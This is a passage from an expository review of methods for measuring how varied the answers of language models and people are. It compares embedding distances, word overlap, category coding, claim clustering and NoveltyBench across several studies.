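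Human ratings have weaknesses too. In pilot tests, raters gave low diversity scores to poor-quality sets even when the replies varied widely, and they struggled with sets of more than ten replies. They were also not very good at rating diversity of content separately from diversity of form.

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) ran a later test on sets of sentences, controlling how many repeated an idea. They had models write four plausible sentences containing each group of given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", then replaced some of the sentences with paraphrases of the others. They also made sets of nonsense. The table gives average scores for sets based on sentences by GPT-4-turbo, with higher values meaning more diversity.

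| Set of four sentences | Word-overlap distance | Mean pairwise distance | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four original sentences | 0.795 | 0.268 | 0.201 |
| One sentence with a paraphrase, and two others | 0.734 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Two sentences, each with a paraphrase | 0.642 | 0.200 | 0.031 |
| One sentence with two paraphrases, and one other | 0.633 | 0.175 | 0.095 |
| Original sentences with their words in random order | 0.968 | 0.276 | 0.213 |
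| Grammatical sentences that make no sense | 0.810 | 0.420 | 0.352 |

All three scores fall when paraphrases replace different sentences, but the mean pairwise distance falls less than it should. In a set with one sentence, two paraphrases of it and one other sentence, three of the six pairs express the same idea. If those pairs had a distance of 0 and the others kept their original average, the mean would be 0.134. The observed mean is 0.175, which implies that paraphrases are about 0.08 apart, nearly a third of the distance between different sentences. This estimate is rough, and the set with only one paraphrase implies a distance of about zero. Still, a pool that repeats one idea in many wordings probably scores as somewhat more diverse than it is.

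Putting the words in random order raises the word-overlap distance almost to its maximum of 1 but hardly affects the embeddings. The embeddings' insensitivity to word order is an advantage here, because scrambled sentences contain no new ideas, but it would be a disadvantage where word order changes the meaning, as in Parupudi's example of the dog and the cat. Grammatical nonsense gets a higher value than the original sentences on all three scores in the table, so none of them protects against nonsense.

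Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the diversity of sets of sentences, after telling it not to count nonsense as diverse. On 70 pairs of sensible sets, GPT-4o and human annotators agreed on which set was more diverse 80.6% of the time on average. The researchers then compared each automatic score with GPT-4o's ratings. For sentences written by GPT-4-turbo, mean pairwise distance matched the ratings in 76.9% of comparisons, while word overlap matched them in 48.4%, which is no better than chance.

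They conclude that embedding-based scores are consistently better, but much of this advantage comes from comparisons that include nonsensical sets. For GPT-4-turbo, when both sets made sense, embedding-based mean pairwise distance agreed with GPT-4o 72.3% of the time and word overlap agreed 73.5% of the time. For sensible sets from the other two models, embeddings led by three and eight percentage points. An embedding-based Vendi Score reached 80.2% agreement on GPT-4-turbo's sensible sets, so for that model the choice of summary score mattered more than the choice between embeddings and word overlap.

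### Longer answers can seem more alike

Creativity researchers had already found that length affects measures of meaning. They call the detail added to an idea "elaboration". "A doorstop" and "a heavy doorstop for keeping the kitchen door open" give the same use for a brick, but the second is more elaborate. In *Application of Latent Semantic Analysis to Divergent Thinking is Biased by Elaboration*, Forthmann, Oyebade and colleagues (2019) used a simulation to show that the number of words in an answer biases originality scores based on latent semantic analysis. This older method gives each word a vector based on the documents it appears in. Removing stopwords reduced the bias, and a correction based on further simulations reduced what remained.

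Longer phrases, like longer lists of ideas, score as more alike, and the causes are similar. Word vectors form a table with one row per word and one column per dimension. Forthmann, Günther and colleagues explained in a 2020 conference talk, *Are longer verbal expressions really semantically more similar to each other?*, that the bias appears when the average of at least one column is not zero. The word vectors then tend to share a direction, and this shared part accumulates when a researcher adds up the vectors of the words in a long phrase.

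Forthmann and colleagues tried several transformations of the columns to reduce the bias and tested the resulting vectors on 12 benchmarks of word meaning in English and German. One transformation, applied to vectors based on which words occur near each other, gave the best results on eight of the 12, so reducing the bias doesn't have to make the vectors less useful.

Length may affect modern embedding models differently, because they do not simply add up fixed word vectors. The direction of the effect can also vary between scoring methods, since the language models in Wenger and Kenett's study scored as more original when they gave longer answers. Researchers should therefore check how length and distance are related in their own data, or compare answers of similar length.

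Another remedy is to score an answer only by the word most remote in meaning from the object. *A mad method to assess idea novelty* proposes this measure, called "maximum associative distance", and finds that it agrees closely with human ratings of answers several words long. The measure can help assess individual originality, but it does not show whether many responders gave the same answer.

### What readers notice in 90 pairs of answers

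Most of these tests used answers no longer than a sentence. Chatbots often write several paragraphs with headings and lists, which leaves more room for form to vary. Qiu and colleagues therefore asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat. They chose pairs from across the range of embedding similarity, leaving out the most and least similar 5%, and edited some answers to add or remove features such as headings and bullet points.

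Three people rated each pair of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. They first rated overall similarity, without knowing that they would later rate meaning and form separately. A day later, they rated the same pairs for similarity in meaning (what the answers said) and in form (how they were written).

Overall similarity ratings depended mostly on meaning. They had a correlation of 0.714 with the meaning ratings after controlling for form, and 0.326 with the form ratings after controlling for meaning. In an additional test, the researchers took three pairs with low embedding similarity and gave both answers in each pair the same kinds of headings, bullets, emphasis, openings and closings. Readers gave these pairs lower meaning ratings than ordinary pairs with low embedding similarity, but equal or slightly higher overall ratings. Matching layouts may therefore make answers seem more alike than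 their content justifies, though three pairs are too few to establish this.

Qiu and colleagues then compared the ratings with 25 automatic measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style, including simple features such as whether an answer contains a list. They also tested StyleDistance, an embedding model trained to capture writing style. The table shows rank correlations for some of these measures.

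| Measure of similarity | Correlation with judged meaning | Correlation with judged form |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| Response length | 0.217 | 0.412 |
| Use of lists | 0.161 | 0.590 |
| Style embedding (StyleDistance) | 0.415 | 0.509 |

The sentence-level measure, called InfoMatch, is a form of sentence-by-sentence matching. If *P* is the average similarity of the best matches for the first answer's sentences, and *R* is the average for the second answer's, the score is

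$$\text{InfoMatch}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the first answer has two sentences, and each has a match of 0.9 in the second answer. The second answer has four sentences, two with matches of 0.9 and two with matches of 0.5. *P* is then 0.9, *R* is 0.7 and InfoMatch is 0.79. The two extra sentences lower the score, but they might barely change a single vector for the whole answer. InfoMatch and the whole-answer measure both used the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so better vectors do not explain InfoMatch's higher correlation.

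The difference between the correlations, 0.417 and 0.606, is large, but 90 pairs are too few to measure it precisely. The 95% intervals are 0.22 to 0.59 for the whole-answer embedding and 0.46 to 0.72 for sentence-level matching. The difference could still be real even though the intervals overlap, particularly because both correlations come from the same pairs. However, Qiu and colleagues describe the sentence-level correlation only as numerically higher. Leaving out pairs with extreme embedding similarity may also have lowered the correlation for whole-answer embeddings more than for other measures.

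Disagreement between readers limits all of these correlations. Two readers' meaning ratings correlated at only 0.445 on average. By a standard formula, even a perfect measure would then correlate at about 0.84 with the average of three ratings. Readers usually repeated their own ratings when they saw a pair again, so they seem to have had different but fairly stable ideas of what counts as the same meaning. Readers agreed with each other more about form, with an average correlation of 0.688.

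The correlation between embedding similarity and judged form is 0.140, which is not clearly different from zero. This is an advantage for a researcher who wants to compare ideas, because bullet points would not affect an ideal measure of content. It is a problem only if the researcher uses embedding similarity to measure how alike two answers seem to readers.

Embeddings may still respond to wording despite their low correlation with the form ratings, which depended heavily on lists, headings and length. Across 500 pairs, embedding similarity had almost no correlation with similarity of length (0.075) or use of headings (−0.020), but it did correlate with word overlap (0.633) and with similarity in the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech (0.535). Answers with the same content tend to share words, so not all of this is an effect of phrasing. But an embedding model could be insensitive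 to layout and still overrate the similarity of answers that share phrases.

The correlation of 0.075 also does not rule out the length bias that creativity researchers found. It measures whether scores change with the difference in length between two answers, while that bias concerns whether two long answers score as more alike than two short ones.

### Comparing different measures on one scale

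An embedding distance of 0.2 and a difference of 500 characters have no common unit. To compare how alike models are on different measures, Qiu and colleagues calculate a normalised similarity:

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

*D*<sub>intra</sub> is the average distance between answers from the same model to the same prompt, and *D*<sub>inter</sub> is the average distance between answers from different models. *D*<sub>random</sub> is the average distance between answers drawn at random from all models and prompts. *N* is 1 if different models' answers are no further apart than one model's own answers, and 0 if they are as far apart as random answers.

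They computed *N* for 18 models and 279 prompts, using at least 30 answers from each model to each prompt. They had removed instructions about style or layout from the prompts because those instructions would have forced the answers to look alike.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
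| Response length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

The last row covers openings such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question". Two answers from the same model differed in whether they had such an opening 7% of the time, compared with 32% for answers from different models, so models have distinct habits of this kind. Qiu and colleagues conclude from the whole set of measures that models "say similar things in different words".

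But *N* depends heavily on the random pairs, most of which are answers to different prompts. As with the unrelated-prompt baseline, almost any relevant answers, including people's, would score well. With that baseline, and with one model's repeated answers as the reference for both groups, the averages from Davey and colleagues give an *N* of roughly 0.86 for different models and 0.73 for different people.

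By raw distance, however, the embeddings of answers from different models are 1.74 times as far apart as those of repeated answers from one model, while their word-overlap distance is only 1.12 times as large. Word-overlap distance has less room to grow because repeated answers from one model already share so little wording that their distance is 0.837 out of a maximum of 1. *N* does not show that models are 90% alike in meaning. Qiu and colleagues advise treating it as a relative ranking and reporting the raw distances beside it.

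### Have models become more alike since 2023?

The choice between comparing whole answers and comparing sentences also affects the evidence on how models are changing. Patel and colleagues tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model gave one list of uses for each of ten objects and one answer to each of 100 Infinity-Chat prompts. The researchers grouped the models into nine successive release periods and measured distances between models from different providers within each period.

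They then fitted a straight line to the distances. For the lists of uses, the average distance fell by 0.01385 per period, from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. For the Infinity-Chat prompts, it fell by only 0.00167 per period, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Releases were less frequent in the early years, so the periods vary in length and these figures are not rates per year.

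Some companies released many more models than others. To stop them from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time choosing one model at random from each family in each period. The slope was negative every time for both sets of prompts, so the decline does not depend on which model represents a family. But this resampling does not measure the uncertainty from having only ten objects or one answer per model. It also can't make up for the small number of models in the earliest periods, which had the most influence on the fitted line.

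List length is another possible explanation. Patel and colleagues represented each list as a single vector and did not control for list length. In the simplified model of list length, making the lists 50% longer would be enough to reduce the distance from 0.50 to 0.40, even if the ideas were just as varied. The larger of the two declines is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether newer models wrote longer lists.

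Qiu and colleagues studied change with fewer models but many more answers from each.

| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 68 open and closed models from 12 providers | 15 open models from five families |
| Releases | March 2023 to July 2026 | One per family in 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Prompts | Ten objects and 100 Infinity-Chat prompts | 279 Infinity-Chat prompts |
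| Answers per model and prompt | 1 | At least 30 |
| Embedding model | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
| What the researchers resampled | Models | Prompts |

Both studies found that whole-answer embeddings of different models had moved closer together. In Qiu and colleagues' study, the average distance between these embeddings fell by 10.0% from 2024 to 2026, but the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6% and the word-overlap distance by 1.2%. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and increased on 14 of them. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models are repeating themselves more but, in many respects, resembling one another less.

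The sentence-level result casts doubt on whether newer models are converging on the same specific points, but does not rule it out. The average difference in length between models' answers rose by 31.5% over the same period. When one answer is much longer than another, many of its sentences may have no close match, which raises the sentence-level distance even if both answers share a main idea. If newer answers were also longer on average, their whole-answer embeddings might have moved closer together for the same reason that those of long lists do. Changes in length could explain part of both trends, and neither study tested this by comparing answers of equal length.

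The embedding models may also contribute to the differences between the studies. Many answers to Infinity-Chat prompts probably exceed the input limit of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, though not that of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so the distances that Patel and colleagues report for these prompts may mainly reflect how the answers begin.

Patel and colleagues cover many more of the models people use than Qiu and colleagues do, so their study is better evidence that the decline in whole-answer distance is widespread. Qiu and colleagues can distinguish repetition within a model from similarity between models, which requires more than one answer per prompt. But they compare only five models in each year, most of them small. They resampled the prompts but not the models, so another five families might show a different trend.

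The measures of content agree better across stages of training than across years. Qiu and colleagues examined OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open models whose developers published a version from each stage. The average embedding distance between the models was 0.252 after they had learned from example answers, and 0.172 after preference optimisation, which trains models to favour answers that evaluators prefer. Sentence-level matching and word overlap also showed the models becoming more alike, while their use of headings and of stock openings and closings became more different. Together, these results are stronger evidence of convergence in content than a fall in embedding distance alone, although they come from only two models.

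### Style embeddings and 826 pairs of essays

Measuring form separately from meaning can show where people and models differ most. Su and colleagues matched 826 essays by people with 826 by language models answering the same questions. The people's essays varied much more than the models' in style but hardly more in meaning. To measure style, they used a model meant to recognise how an author writes regardless of topic.

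| Score | People, meaning | Models, meaning | People, style | Models, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Vendi Score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |

The scores for meaning largely reflect differences between the essay topics, so they do not show that models' ideas are as varied as people's. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) distinguishes per-input diversity, which is variety among answers to one prompt, from across-input diversity, which is variety among answers to different prompts. Su and colleagues kept only one essay per question, so they measured across-input diversity.

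If a model wrote exactly the same essay every time it received a particular question, its score for meaning in this comparison would not change, because the pool contains only one of those essays. To find out whether people make more varied arguments than models, a researcher would need several essays from each group on each question, and would have to compare only essays on the same question.

The style result is less vulnerable to this problem because changing the topic should have little effect on style embeddings. But these embeddings are not completely independent of content, so a difference in style scores could include some difference in content. In the ratings by Qiu and colleagues, StyleDistance correlated with judged meaning almost as strongly as the ordinary embedding did (0.415 and 0.417). However, StyleDistance is not the style model used for the essays, and the correlation may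 arise partly because answers with similar content also tend to have a similar form.

The uniform style of the AI essays is compatible with the distinct habits that Qiu and colleagues found in each model. Models can differ consistently in their length, headings and stock openings while still varying much less in style than people do. Measuring how much of the human range of style the models cover would require human answers to the same 279 prompts.

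## Measuring ideas apart from their wording

A researcher can judge whether two answers contain the same idea instead of measuring the distance between them. Deng and colleagues give two examples of how embeddings can get this wrong. One participant suggested "eating more fruits and vegetables daily to strengthen the body", and another wrote "eat plenty of fruit every day, especially apples, oranges, bananas, and cherries". These are nearly the same idea, but their cosine similarity is only 0.37. A language model proposed a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, and those descriptions have a similarity of 0.71, largely because both mention sensors, tracking and a companion app.

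If people vary their wording more than models do, errors like these will exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are. Two hand-picked pairs can't show how common such errors are. Grouping answers by idea avoids them, but someone then has to decide which answers express the same idea.

### Coding ideas by category

Deng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to code the fitness products that people and GPT-4o had proposed. Claude first gave each product free-form labels for its health goal, psychological appeal and product type, which produced 49 health goals, 106 appeals and 37 product types. It then merged these labels into seven themes for each of the three dimensions.

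The researchers revised the themes themselves. For example, they separated balance from flexibility because balance boards and stretching aids serve different goals, and they merged instruction with progress tracking because many products fitted both. The final scheme has nine health goals, nine appeals and ten product types. GPT-4o used it to assign each idea one goal, one appeal and one product type. For instance, it classified a portable dumbbell set for use on holiday under strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

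They calculated three scores from the codes. The first is the number of categories that a pool uses, out of 28. The second is the number of different combinations of goal, appeal and type, out of a possible 9 × 9 × 10 = 810. The third is the average number of dimensions on which two ideas differ, from 0 to 3.

A coding scheme can detect only the differences its categories cover. This one has no "other" category, so a very unusual idea may end up grouped with the ordinary ideas most similar to it. The scheme also works only for fitness products, so a study of metaphors would need a new one.

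To check the labels, Deng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash code the ideas again. The two models chose the same label 76.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70. If the disagreements were independent across dimensions, the models would have given the same full combination of labels to about 45% of the ideas.

The totals were much more stable than the individual labels. GPT-4o found 89 combinations among its own 990 ideas and 208 among the people's. Gemini found 90 and 224.

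### The same ideas under five scores

Deng and colleagues also applied two embedding scores to the ideas. The first is 100 minus 100 times the centroid similarity, so higher values mean more diversity. For the second, they linked any two ideas with a cosine similarity above 0.80, counted each connected group as one concept, and reported the number of concepts as a percentage of the number of ideas. Links can form chains, so two quite different ideas may count as one concept if a third idea resembles both.

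They repeatedly drew ten people and ten GPT-4o sessions, with ten ideas from each, and scored the resulting pools. The standardised gap in the table is the difference between the average human and GPT-4o scores, divided by how much scores typically vary between draws.

| Score | People | GPT-4o | Standardised gap | People ÷ GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories used | 26.34 | 18.76 | 6.82 | 1.40 |
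| Category combinations | 59.22 | 39.54 | 5.03 | 1.50 |
| Average category distance | 2.40 | 2.05 | 6.62 | 1.17 |
| Linked clusters | 99.3% | 86.4% | 4.59 | 1.15 |
| Centroid diversity | 11.53 | 7.01 | 16.40 | 1.64 |

The standardised gap by centroid similarity is 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the gaps by category, and Deng and colleagues take this as support for their concern that embeddings exaggerate the human lead. But a standardised gap also grows when a score varies little between draws, and the standard deviation of GPT-4o's centroid score was only 0.12, compared with 0.37 for people. By simple ratios, people's lead is still largest on centroid similarity, but only slightly larger than their lead in category combinations. These ratios are not strictly comparable either, because the scores have different ranges. Deng and colleagues caution that their comparison does not show a true gap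 or how much embeddings inflate it.

The small gap for linked clusters depends on the size of the pool. In a pool of 100 ideas, most of GPT-4o's ideas had no close match. With all 990 ideas, GPT-4o's score fell from 86.4% to 47.8%, while the people's score hardly changed.

Changing the prompt gives stronger evidence that the measure matters. Deng and colleagues gave some sessions a randomly chosen persona. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model drafted ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expanded them into full ideas. The scores below are for all the ideas in each condition.

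| Source of ideas | Category combinations | Average category distance | Linked clusters | Centroid diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 89 | 2.05 | 47.8% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 162 | 2.38 | 78.0% | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o, personas | 208 | 2.40 | 97.9% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, personas and chain of thought | 264 | 2.51 | 100.0% | 10.1 |
| People | 208 | 2.43 | 98.8% | 11.6 |

With personas and chain of thought together, GPT-4o's pool was more diverse than the human pool by category combinations and category distance, but less diverse by centroid similarity. The same was true of two newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 263 combinations with a centroid score of 10.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 274 with a score of 11.3. No model could exceed people in the number of categories used, because people had used all 28.

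Chain of thought may have helped partly because the model wrote all ten ideas together, whereas people in the main comparison submitted theirs one at a time. When the model also worked one idea at a time, combining personas with chain of thought still produced its most diverse pool, but the gain over personas alone was smaller. In pools of 83 responders each, the model with personas and chain of thought produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people and 184 for people given similar instructions to draft and revise.

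People's responses still scored as more varied than AI responses on centroid similarity. This may be because people used more varied wording, or because their ideas differed in ways that the categories ignore. For example, a hiking app that follows bird migrations and an ordinary route planner might receive the same three labels. The scores cannot separate these explanations, but readers could do so by judging how much the ideas differ in a sample of pairs with the same labels.

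### Why Dong and Yakura reached the opposite verdict

Dong and Yakura found that every pool of simulated writers was less diverse than every human pool. Their study differs from the one by Deng and colleagues in its measure, task and prompts.

Only the measure has direct evidence behind it. Dong and Yakura used centroid similarity, and by that score people also did better than every GPT-4o condition in the fitness study. GPT-4o with personas reached 73% of the human score, close to the 75% that Dong and Yakura report for Claude. The studies used different embedding models, so the closeness may be a coincidence. But switching from categories to centroid similarity reverses the result for the same fitness ideas.

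Dong and Yakura's result would not necessarily reverse if they counted categories. They embedded one-line metaphors that all followed the same pattern, which leaves less room for repeated details such as sensors and companion apps. Shared style is therefore less likely to explain why the models' metaphors are similar than why their fitness products are.

In Dong and Yakura's experiment, some people wrote their own metaphors but received AI suggestions for the explanations. When the researchers embedded only the metaphors, average similarity was 0.007 higher in this group than among people working alone, a difference that could easily be chance. When they embedded the explanations too, the difference rose to 0.046 and was clearly significant. They conclude that AI left the ideas diverse but made their expression more alike. Some of the convergence could also be in content, because explanations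 contain reasons as well as wording.

The prompts also differed. Dong and Yakura used demographic personas and did not ask models to draft several metaphors and revise them. That omission alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall. Each responder's first idea in the fitness study is the closest match to one metaphor per writer. In groups of ten first ideas, GPT-4o with personas but no chain of thought averaged 9.5 category combinations and a category distance of 2.34, compared with 9.0 and 2.39 for people.

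The type of persona and the task could still matter. Dong and Yakura have released their data, so other researchers could label what each metaphor compares the experience to and count the comparisons. If the simulated writers still produced fewer comparisons, the measure could not be the main reason for the disagreement.

### Splitting answers into claims

A fitness idea fits into three categories, but an essay about democracy contains dozens of points, so *What and Whose Knowledge?* measures diversity among individual claims rather than whole answers. The researchers gave each model 200 differently worded requests about each topic. Llama 3.1 70B then extracted the separate claims from the answers, three sentences at a time, producing 70 million claims in total.

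The researchers grouped the claims one at a time, using an embedding model to find the six earlier claims most similar to each. An entailment model then checked whether the new claim and each candidate implied each other. If they did, the two went into the same cluster. In a trial with ten candidates per claim, 98.4% of the matches were among the six most similar.

In the study's example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the same sentence with "not" added, although the two contradict each other. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" makes an entirely different claim, but its similarity to the original is still 0.805. Clustering by embeddings could put all three sentences together.

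The stricter method makes the opposite error more often. The researchers had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the claims in each cluster belonged together and check for claims missing from it.

| How claims were grouped | Cohesion of clusters | Ungrouped claims that belonged in a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment | 4.17 | 13.8% |
| Embedding similarity | 3.48 | 0.4% |

Entailment therefore tends to overcount claims by separating equivalent ones, while embeddings tend to undercount them by merging different ones. The cohesion ratings are uncertain, since two people's ratings of 100 clusters had a correlation of only 0.44 before a third person settled their disagreements.

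Counting claims also leads to different conclusions about the models than averaging the cosine similarities between whole answers. The averages showed no difference by model size and little change over time for most models. Diversity measured by the effective number of claims rose with newer releases in every model family except Qwen, and GPT-5 was more than five times as diverse as GPT-4o. Compared with medium-sized models, small models produced about 219 more effective claims per topic and large models about 186 fewer.

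The rise over time is compatible with the finding by Patel and colleagues that models' answers have become more similar. They compared answers from different models, while *What and Whose Knowledge?* counts the claims in one model's answers to many requests. Even within one model, a higher claim count does not necessarily mean that the answers differ more. Fifty answers that all contain the same twenty claims have an effective number of claims of 20, although they all make the same points. If fifty short answers each make one of only ten claims, the effective number is at most 10, although the answers often differ. Claim counts help measure how much information readers could find across a model's answers. Measuring how much two people's answers differ requires comparing the claims in each answer.

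### Training a same-or-different classifier

Researchers can also label pairs of answers by hand and train a classifier to imitate their judgements. *NoveltyBench* treats two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names does not count as different.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model-written answers. They used 1,000 to train a classifier based on DeBERTa, a relatively small language model that reads both texts together, and kept 100 for testing. The paper's main text reports that the classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of the test pairs, but the appendix gives 71%. Either way, it did better than word overlap and OpenAI models trained on the same pairs.

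To count the distinct answers in a pool, the program compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. Errors accumulate, particularly when a pool contains many ideas. Suppose the classifier misjudges one in five matching pairs and one in five differing pairs, and its errors are independent. Ten different ideas would then form only about 5.5 groups on average, while ten wordings of one idea would form about two. Such errors make varied and repetitive pools look more alike than they are. The actual classifier probably splits repeated ideas less often, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 1.76 groups per ten answers.

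Most of the leading models in the study averaged fewer than three groups per ten answers. Smaller models did better, with 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B and 5.66 for Gemma 2 2B. Since a weak model may produce varied but poor answers, *NoveltyBench* also has a score that gives credit for quality only when an answer is new:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,n_i\,u_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=0.8^{\,i-1}$$

Here *u*ᵢ is the quality of the *i*th answer from 1 to 10, and *n*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The weight *w*ᵢ shrinks by a fifth with each further answer, on the assumption that after each answer a user asks for another 80% of the time. If three answers all have a quality of 8 but the second repeats the first, the score is 5.4 instead of 8. By this measure, Llama 3.2 1B fell to 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, but Gemma 2 2B had the highest score of all 20 models, 4.63.

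Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro each answered, eight times, the 100 prompts that eight of the researchers had answered. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly, the people gave eight different names, including Jumpy, Oolong and Greg. Three of the five GPT-4o answers shown in the paper were "Silver Mist" or "Silvermist". Rewording the prompt or telling the models to be unique made their answers only slightly more varied. All three models' answers were roughly as varied as the people's when the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one each time.

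That last result shows that the models can produce varied answers, but not that separate users would receive them. The people answered independently, while each model was avoiding its own earlier answers in a single conversation. The classifier may also be less accurate for people's answers, because it was trained on pairs written by models and many of the human answers were only a word or two long.

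### Labelling ideas with a language model

A language model can label the idea in each answer without a fixed list of categories. Schaeffer and colleagues used two procedures. For metaphors about time, Claude Fable 5 read the answers in batches and added a new label whenever no existing one fitted. It could merge labels only after it had finished, and a separate session reviewed each proposed merger. This keeps the labels consistent across thousands of answers, but an early mistake can affect every later batch. For other prompts, Claude labelled 100 answers per request, and each request was independent. An error then affects only one request, but labels from different requests may not match.

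Agreement depends partly on how researchers treat synonyms. When a second session labelled 100 of the newer time metaphors without access to the existing labels, it used one of the same names for 89 of them. When the researchers counted synonyms as matches, the two sessions agreed on all 100. Both sessions used the same model and could have made the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between different models or between a model and people.

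A model that only names ideas, without rating their similarity, could still favour its own answers by drawing finer distinctions among them. This was a particular risk in the fitness study, where GPT-4o coded its own ideas. When Gemini coded the same ideas, GPT-4o with personas and chain of thought still produced more combinations than people did, 283 to 224, so self-coding doesn't explain the model's lead. But both models used a category list that Claude had drafted, and their agreement doesn't show that people would code the ideas the same way. Human coders who don't know the source of each idea could check a random sample.

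Some of the newer answers about time contain several ideas, which poses a separate problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 6.23 metaphors when every metaphor was counted, but only 1.86 among answers with a single metaphor. The higher number describes the variety users would see if they read every suggestion, while the lower one applies when models give only one.

Researchers should use the same rule to count ideas from models and people. But if models list five options and people give one, counting every option gives the models five chances to add an idea. The simplest remedy is to ask for exactly one idea, and the next best is to count only the first. Leaving out answers with several ideas can distort the comparison, because it may remove most of some models' answers. For example, one of the 15 models gave several metaphors in 86% of its answers.

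### How finely to group ideas

Whether a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope are the same idea depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing what to manufacture would treat them as different products, but both add sensors and an app to ordinary gym equipment. Under Deng and colleagues' scheme, they would probably differ in health goal but share an appeal and a product type, giving a distance of 1 out of 3. A smart kettlebell and a smart dumbbell might get identical labels. *NoveltyBench* would count two ideas as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other.

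The size of the human lead can depend considerably on the level of detail at which ideas are compared. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's ideas covered 82% as many categories as people's ideas did, but only 43% as many combinations of categories.

Very broad and very narrow groups both hide differences between pools. If every fitness product counts as one idea, all pools score the same. If any difference in detail makes an idea new, nearly every answer is unique and all pools score close to the maximum. Narrower groups also require harder judgements, so labellers may agree less often.

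The time metaphors were repetitive at one level and varied at another. Most of the newer answers compared time to a river, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that they used the image to make 49 different points, such as that nobody can keep a moment. Because some points were more common than others, the effective number was about 15. Whether these answers count as one idea or several depends on whether a researcher is studying imagery or what models say about time.

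A scheme with several dimensions, like the one for fitness products, partly avoids this choice because it can count two ideas as partly alike. Researchers still have to choose the dimensions and decide how broad each category is. They can test how much those choices matter by merging or splitting categories and checking whether the same group still comes out more diverse.

### Rewriting answers into one style

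Another approach still uses embeddings but first tries to remove differences in wording. A language model rewrites every answer in the same plain form, such as one short sentence that names a product and its main purpose, and the researcher embeds the rewritten answers. Unlike grouping, this approach can measure degrees of similarity and needs no list of categories.

The rewriting has to treat human and AI answers alike, and using the same instructions for both does not ensure this. AI answers may already be close to the rewriting model's own style, so the model would change human answers more. If it also replaced unusual details with familiar ones, most of the lost details would come from human answers. It might have to guess what a two-word answer means, adding ideas that the person never had. The required length also determines how much detail survives, so researchers still have to decide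 how finely to distinguish ideas.

Dong and Yakura provide some indirect evidence. In their AI-assisted groups, non-native English speakers could work in their native language, and 84 of 228 did so. GPT-4o translated their answers, and the writers could edit the translations. Their metaphors had an average centroid similarity of 0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who worked in English and 0.442 for native speakers. Translation by a single model therefore did not make these writers' metaphors look more alike than the others'. But the writers chose which language to work in, and translation is meant to preserve details that rewriting into a short standard form would remove.

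A direct test of rewriting would use pairs of answers that readers have judged to express the same idea or different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers express the same idea. Rewriting would be worthwhile if it made cosine similarity a more accurate predictor for both human and model answers. It should also give the two suggestions about eating fruit a higher similarity score than the kettlebell and the jump rope.
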